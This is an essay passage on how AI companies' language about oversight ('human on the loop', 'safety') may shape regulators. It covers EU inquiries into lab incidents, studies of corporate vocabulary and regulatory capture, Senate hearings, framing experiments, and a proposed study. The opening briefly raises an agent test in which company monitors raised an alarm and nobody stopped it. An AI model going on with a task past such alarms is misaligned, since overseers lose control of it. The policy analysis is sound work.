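The summer's incidents may force an earlier answer under the rules for general-purpose models. The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Each of those three terms could mean either approving each step or monitoring.

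On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December, but *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the decision may slip into January. The penalty could reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research.

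It is too early to tell whether regulators will adopt the labs' account of oversight. American agencies have accepted monitoring, but only in voluntary guidance that is less than two months old and mainly concerns training and testing. The Commission has asked about monitoring but has not said what would satisfy it. If it opens a case and the Act applies, it may have to decide whether a company still controls an agent when the company's monitors raise an alarm and nobody stops the test.

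## What studies find about company language and lawmakers

When a company's phrase appears in a law, officials may have borrowed it, but the match doesn't show that the phrase changed their minds, since people also borrow words to express views they already hold. Researchers have also counted the words companies use, interviewed people who work on AI policy, read hearing transcripts, and sent legislators different versions of a message. Most of this work concerns civilian AI, and almost none of it directly tests phrases such as "human on the loop".

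### Which words the labs use

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They counted how often OpenAI used words for 75 concepts each year and read the passages that mentioned ethics. Only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8 percent) contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article with the most mentions announced the hiring of a compliance chief and used the word only for his former job title at Uber. These are some of the yearly counts for the website:

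| Word | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 |
| risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |

Wilfley and colleagues argue that OpenAI made ethics part of safety, which gives technical staff more say and sidelines social scientists and affected communities. They also accuse the company of ethics washing. Their word counts support the first claim better than the second, because a company can work on fairness without calling it ethics. The counts aren't adjusted for how much OpenAI published, so some of the growth may only reflect more publishing. Words can change meaning over time, and "policy" peaked at 143 mentions in 2017, when it was mostly a technical term for the rule a trained AI system uses to choose its actions.

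If American officials take their vocabulary from OpenAI, they are more likely to pick up "safety" and "risk" than "ethics". That would fit the state laws on frontier models, which concern catastrophic risk, but Wilfley and colleagues did not compare OpenAI's words with any law. The nine words they tracked most closely also do not include "oversight".

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "accountability", and analyzed 75 of the results. They used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text assigns authority and blame. They concluded that the companies spread responsibility among themselves, users, governments and civil society, but leave unclear who would face consequences if harm occurred.

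One example from De and colleagues concerns automation bias. Google wrote that users should not place "more faith in its correctness than is warranted", which makes users partly responsible for resisting the bias. The EU AI Act assigns its explicit duty on automation bias to the company that builds a high-risk system. De and colleagues also quote Anthropic's request that rules be "as surgical as possible" and Google's warning against changing liability law without thorough research.

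Google also wrote that leaving some contentious uses of AI to companies alone would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues interpret this as a way for Google to keep its authority over everything else. They may be right, but a reader who trusts Google more could take the sentence at face value, and nothing in the document settles which reading is correct. De and colleagues acknowledge that their method is interpretive. The documents they studied also predate SB 53, which lets California fine a lab for breaking its own safety framework, so the law now provides some of the accountability they found missing.

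Like the earlier studies by de Laat, Mao and Evers, this research covers what companies said. De and colleagues recommend surveys and controlled experiments to learn how audiences react.

### What insiders and reporters describe

In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed policy experts about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Such experts can describe what they have seen companies do in private. The paper defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. Under this definition, persuading officials to pass a good law is influence but not capture.

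The standard for capture is harder to meet than the four-part influence test, which covers only whether a company's wording changed a policy. Anthropic influenced California's SB 1047 by asking for amendments and getting several of them. That would count as capture only if the amendments left the public worse off, and people who agree on the facts disagree about whether they did. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, and the experts named 14 different goals.

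Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts, including a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that builds general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings, came up in 13, and influence through universities in 10.

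Agenda-setting is the item on the list closest to framing, and some examples involved safety frameworks. One think tank executive worried that announcements like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. SB 53 later showed that this worry was at least partly justified. The former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want a law that codifies what it already does, because competitors would then have to match it.

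The same staffer said companies like to argue in the "technical weeds" because they have the statistics and officials do not. This complicates the five oversight questions. An official who asks how many seconds a supervisor has per target may have to accept the vendor's answer. The problem is smaller if the government's own testers measure the time, which is one reason the proposed cuts to the Pentagon's testing office matter.

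Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. Their testimony is weakest as evidence about framing, because a staffer can remember a lobbyist's visit or a donation but cannot report having absorbed a company's phrase without noticing. Wei and colleagues also chose the experts for their knowledge and access rather than at random, and showing them a list that included agenda-setting probably made them more likely to mention it.

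Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searched news reports for industry influence. They listed 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Several, such as bribery, have little to do with wording, but one is "Government adopting industry framing", in which officials repeat industry's position, or consider only that position, and play down others.

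Two members of the team labeled each of 100 articles. Of these, 25 were drawn at random from the researchers' own collection, and 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. The team counted 249 instances of the mechanisms, with 79 in the researchers' collection (about 3.2 per article) and 170 in the Reuters stories (about 2.3 per article). The gap is much larger for lobbying, which appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' collection and 3 percent of the Reuters stories. The totals therefore depend heavily on who picked the articles.

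The totals also depend on who read the articles. Before discussing their labels, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and none of the same for 35. They then settled each disagreement together, which is normal, but another pair could easily have reached different totals.

The 249 instances also cannot be counted as capture in Wei and colleagues' sense, because nobody checked whether they made any policy worse. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency rests more on their wider reading about the industry than on these counts.

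In 49 of the articles, somebody gave a reason for weaker regulation, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15). Birhane and colleagues grouped the reasons into 11 recurring arguments, and none of them is that people already supervise the AI. But the articles covered AI summits, and that argument is more likely to come up when officials buy a weapon or write guidance, so its absence is only weak evidence that it matters less in public debate than its critics fear.

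### What senators repeated

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach grouped statements by theme and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies advance American values by building it.

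The first belief is the easiest to trace. At the first hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems "aren't yet capable" of it. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification. Blumenthal had heard Altman's testimony and may have taken the idea from him. But people hoped that computers would help to cure cancer long before OpenAI existed, so Blumenthal could have picked it up almost anywhere.

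Leach also pairs a remark by Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, who told senators that "The AI genie is already out of the bottle", with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same metaphor. Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have borrowed it from Dally's testimony. Booker may have heard it from another company, or both may have used a very common expression.

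The belief in inevitability could matter most for regulation, because it rules out options before anyone debates them. Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. But two of the three witnesses at that hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for a pause, so he had heard from both sides. He gave competition as his reason, not a company's argument.

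Most witnesses had some connection to the technology industry, though fewer represented it than Leach suggests. Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and puts the figure at ten out of sixteen. But Leach's own list of 21 witnesses labels only 8 as purely from the industry, and another 5 as academics or former employees with industry ties. Some of these 13 came to criticize, including William Saunders, who had left OpenAI's technical staff and testified at a hearing called "Insiders' Perspectives".

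A transcript can show that a senator repeated an idea after hearing it, but not what the senator believed before. Leach also doesn't compare these hearings with ones that had no company witnesses, and none of the three beliefs concerns human supervision. The armed services committees would be a better place to use this method to study terms like "human in the loop". The sample would have to include government witnesses, because an American general urged senators in 2020 to prefer a "human on the loop".

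### Experiments on legislators and the public

Only an experiment can separate the effect of wording from everything else officials hear. If researchers randomly assign officials to receive different messages, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a large difference in their responses must come from the messages.

The best experiment on lawmakers is by Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. With a think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some received expert information and the rest received only background on the think tank. The emails also emphasized either technological competition or ethics. According to The Living Library, one story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly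 arrested because of facial recognition.

Schiff and Schiff measured whether offices clicked on links, registered for a webinar and attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent compared with the background email, and stories raised it by 34 percent. They consider the two equally effective because the difference is so small. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the background email, about 13 would have responded to a story. Legislators engaged equally with the ethical and competitive framings.

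That last result counts against a simple theory of framing, at least for attention. But Schiff and Schiff did not measure support for bills, and a legislator who clicks on a link about ethics may go on to support very different bills from one who clicks on a link about competition. The sender was also a think tank, not a company with something to sell, and the person who clicked may have been an aide. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2025), by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes how American AI policymaking looked bipartisan at first and then split along party lines, so the two framings might now divide legislators in a way they did not before.

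Experiments on the wording used for weapons have tested members of the public. In a survey of 1,000 Americans that Charli Carpenter described on Duck of Minerva, half answered a question about "autonomous weapons" and half one about "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference, and nearly 40 percent of all respondents were strongly opposed. With 500 people per version, a gap of less than about 6 percentage points could be chance, so the survey rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

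Both of Carpenter's labels describe a machine that decides for itself. The labels companies use differ in a more important way, because "on the loop" indicates that a person is present. That mattered to opponents of autonomous weapons in Carpenter's research, who repeatedly wrote that "a human must remain in the loop", Good Authority reports. People who object mainly to the absence of a person might be reassured that one is present, even if that person has only half a second to act. Nobody has tested this by describing the same weapon both ways.

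Surveys that compare a weapon needing human approval with one that fires by itself change both what the weapon does and what it is called. A difference in support could be a sensible response to what the weapon does, so these surveys don't isolate the effect of language.

People respond to facts about how weapons perform. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarizes a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied information about the risk of hitting the wrong target and the identity of the enemy. The risk information had a similar effect in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. If officials respond as the public does, figures on errors and reaction times could matter more to them than a label, provided they see the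 figures.

### What drivers make of a name

Research on cars comes closest to testing a company's label for human supervision, though it studies drivers rather than officials. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers about five systems that steer and control a car's speed while the driver supervises. The researchers told drivers the names of the systems, but not the car brands or what the systems could do.

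Among drivers asked about Tesla's name "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or less for each of the other names, which included Cadillac's "Super Cruise" and Nissan's "ProPILOT Assist". But Cadillac had designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving on certain highways, while Tesla told drivers using Autopilot to keep their hands on the wheel.

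The survey does not fully isolate the effect of the name, because Autopilot was already famous. Some respondents may have been thinking of news stories or videos about Teslas, and invented names would have avoided this. Still, people who knew little except a name had clear opinions about how much supervision the machine needed, and those opinions did not match the makers' instructions.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to regulators. Officials have advisers, can demand test results and do not usually approve a weapon because of its name. But a member of Congress who reads one line about a drone in a briefing is in much the same position as those drivers. In California, a law in force since 2023 bars carmakers from giving a driver-assistance feature a name that would make a reasonable person think the car can drive itself. There seems to be no similar rule for describing a weapon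 as having a "human on the loop".

### The missing study

No published experiment appears to have tested whether describing the same AI system with different oversight labels changes what officials would accept. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Officials could read about a gun that defends a base against a swarm of drones. Half would read that the gun has "a human on the loop", and half that it fires without approval unless a person stops it. Both descriptions are accurate, so researchers would not have to deceive anyone. Some officials in each half would also learn how few of the targets the supervisor has time to judge.

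The officials would then say whether the oversight is adequate, choose between draft clauses and list their questions for the vendor. The questions may be the most revealing of these responses. If officials who read "on the loop" are less likely to ask about reaction time, the phrase has made that issue seem settled.

Finding enough officials is the main difficulty. To detect a difference of 10 percentage points reliably, researchers would need roughly 390 people in each of the four groups, or about 1,560 in all, but Congress has only 535 voting members. Schiff and Schiff's list of state legislative offices is long enough, but more than one in five offices would have to answer. Congressional aides, who do much of the drafting, and Pentagon acquisition staff, who do much of the buying, are more numerous. A Modern War Institute article about what shapes American service members' trust in military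 AI suggests that researchers can study them too.

Another design needs fewer people. The political scientist Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that he had worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and briefed about 75 legislators on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator, whose other 12 bills served as a comparison. That gives about 1,200 pairs of legislator and bill, 300 of them with a briefing. Pairs that involve the same person are not independent, so they carry less information than 1,200 separate people would, but far more than 75. Someone who already briefs members on the annual defense bill could use the same method and vary only how the briefing describes human supervision.

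The result would also help lawmakers choose a remedy. If the label affects officials only when they lack the figures, Congress could solve most of the problem by requiring the military to report them. If the label also affects officials who have the figures, reporting will not be enough, and lawmakers would have a case for defining the phrase in law or restricting its use, as California did with the names of driver-assistance features.
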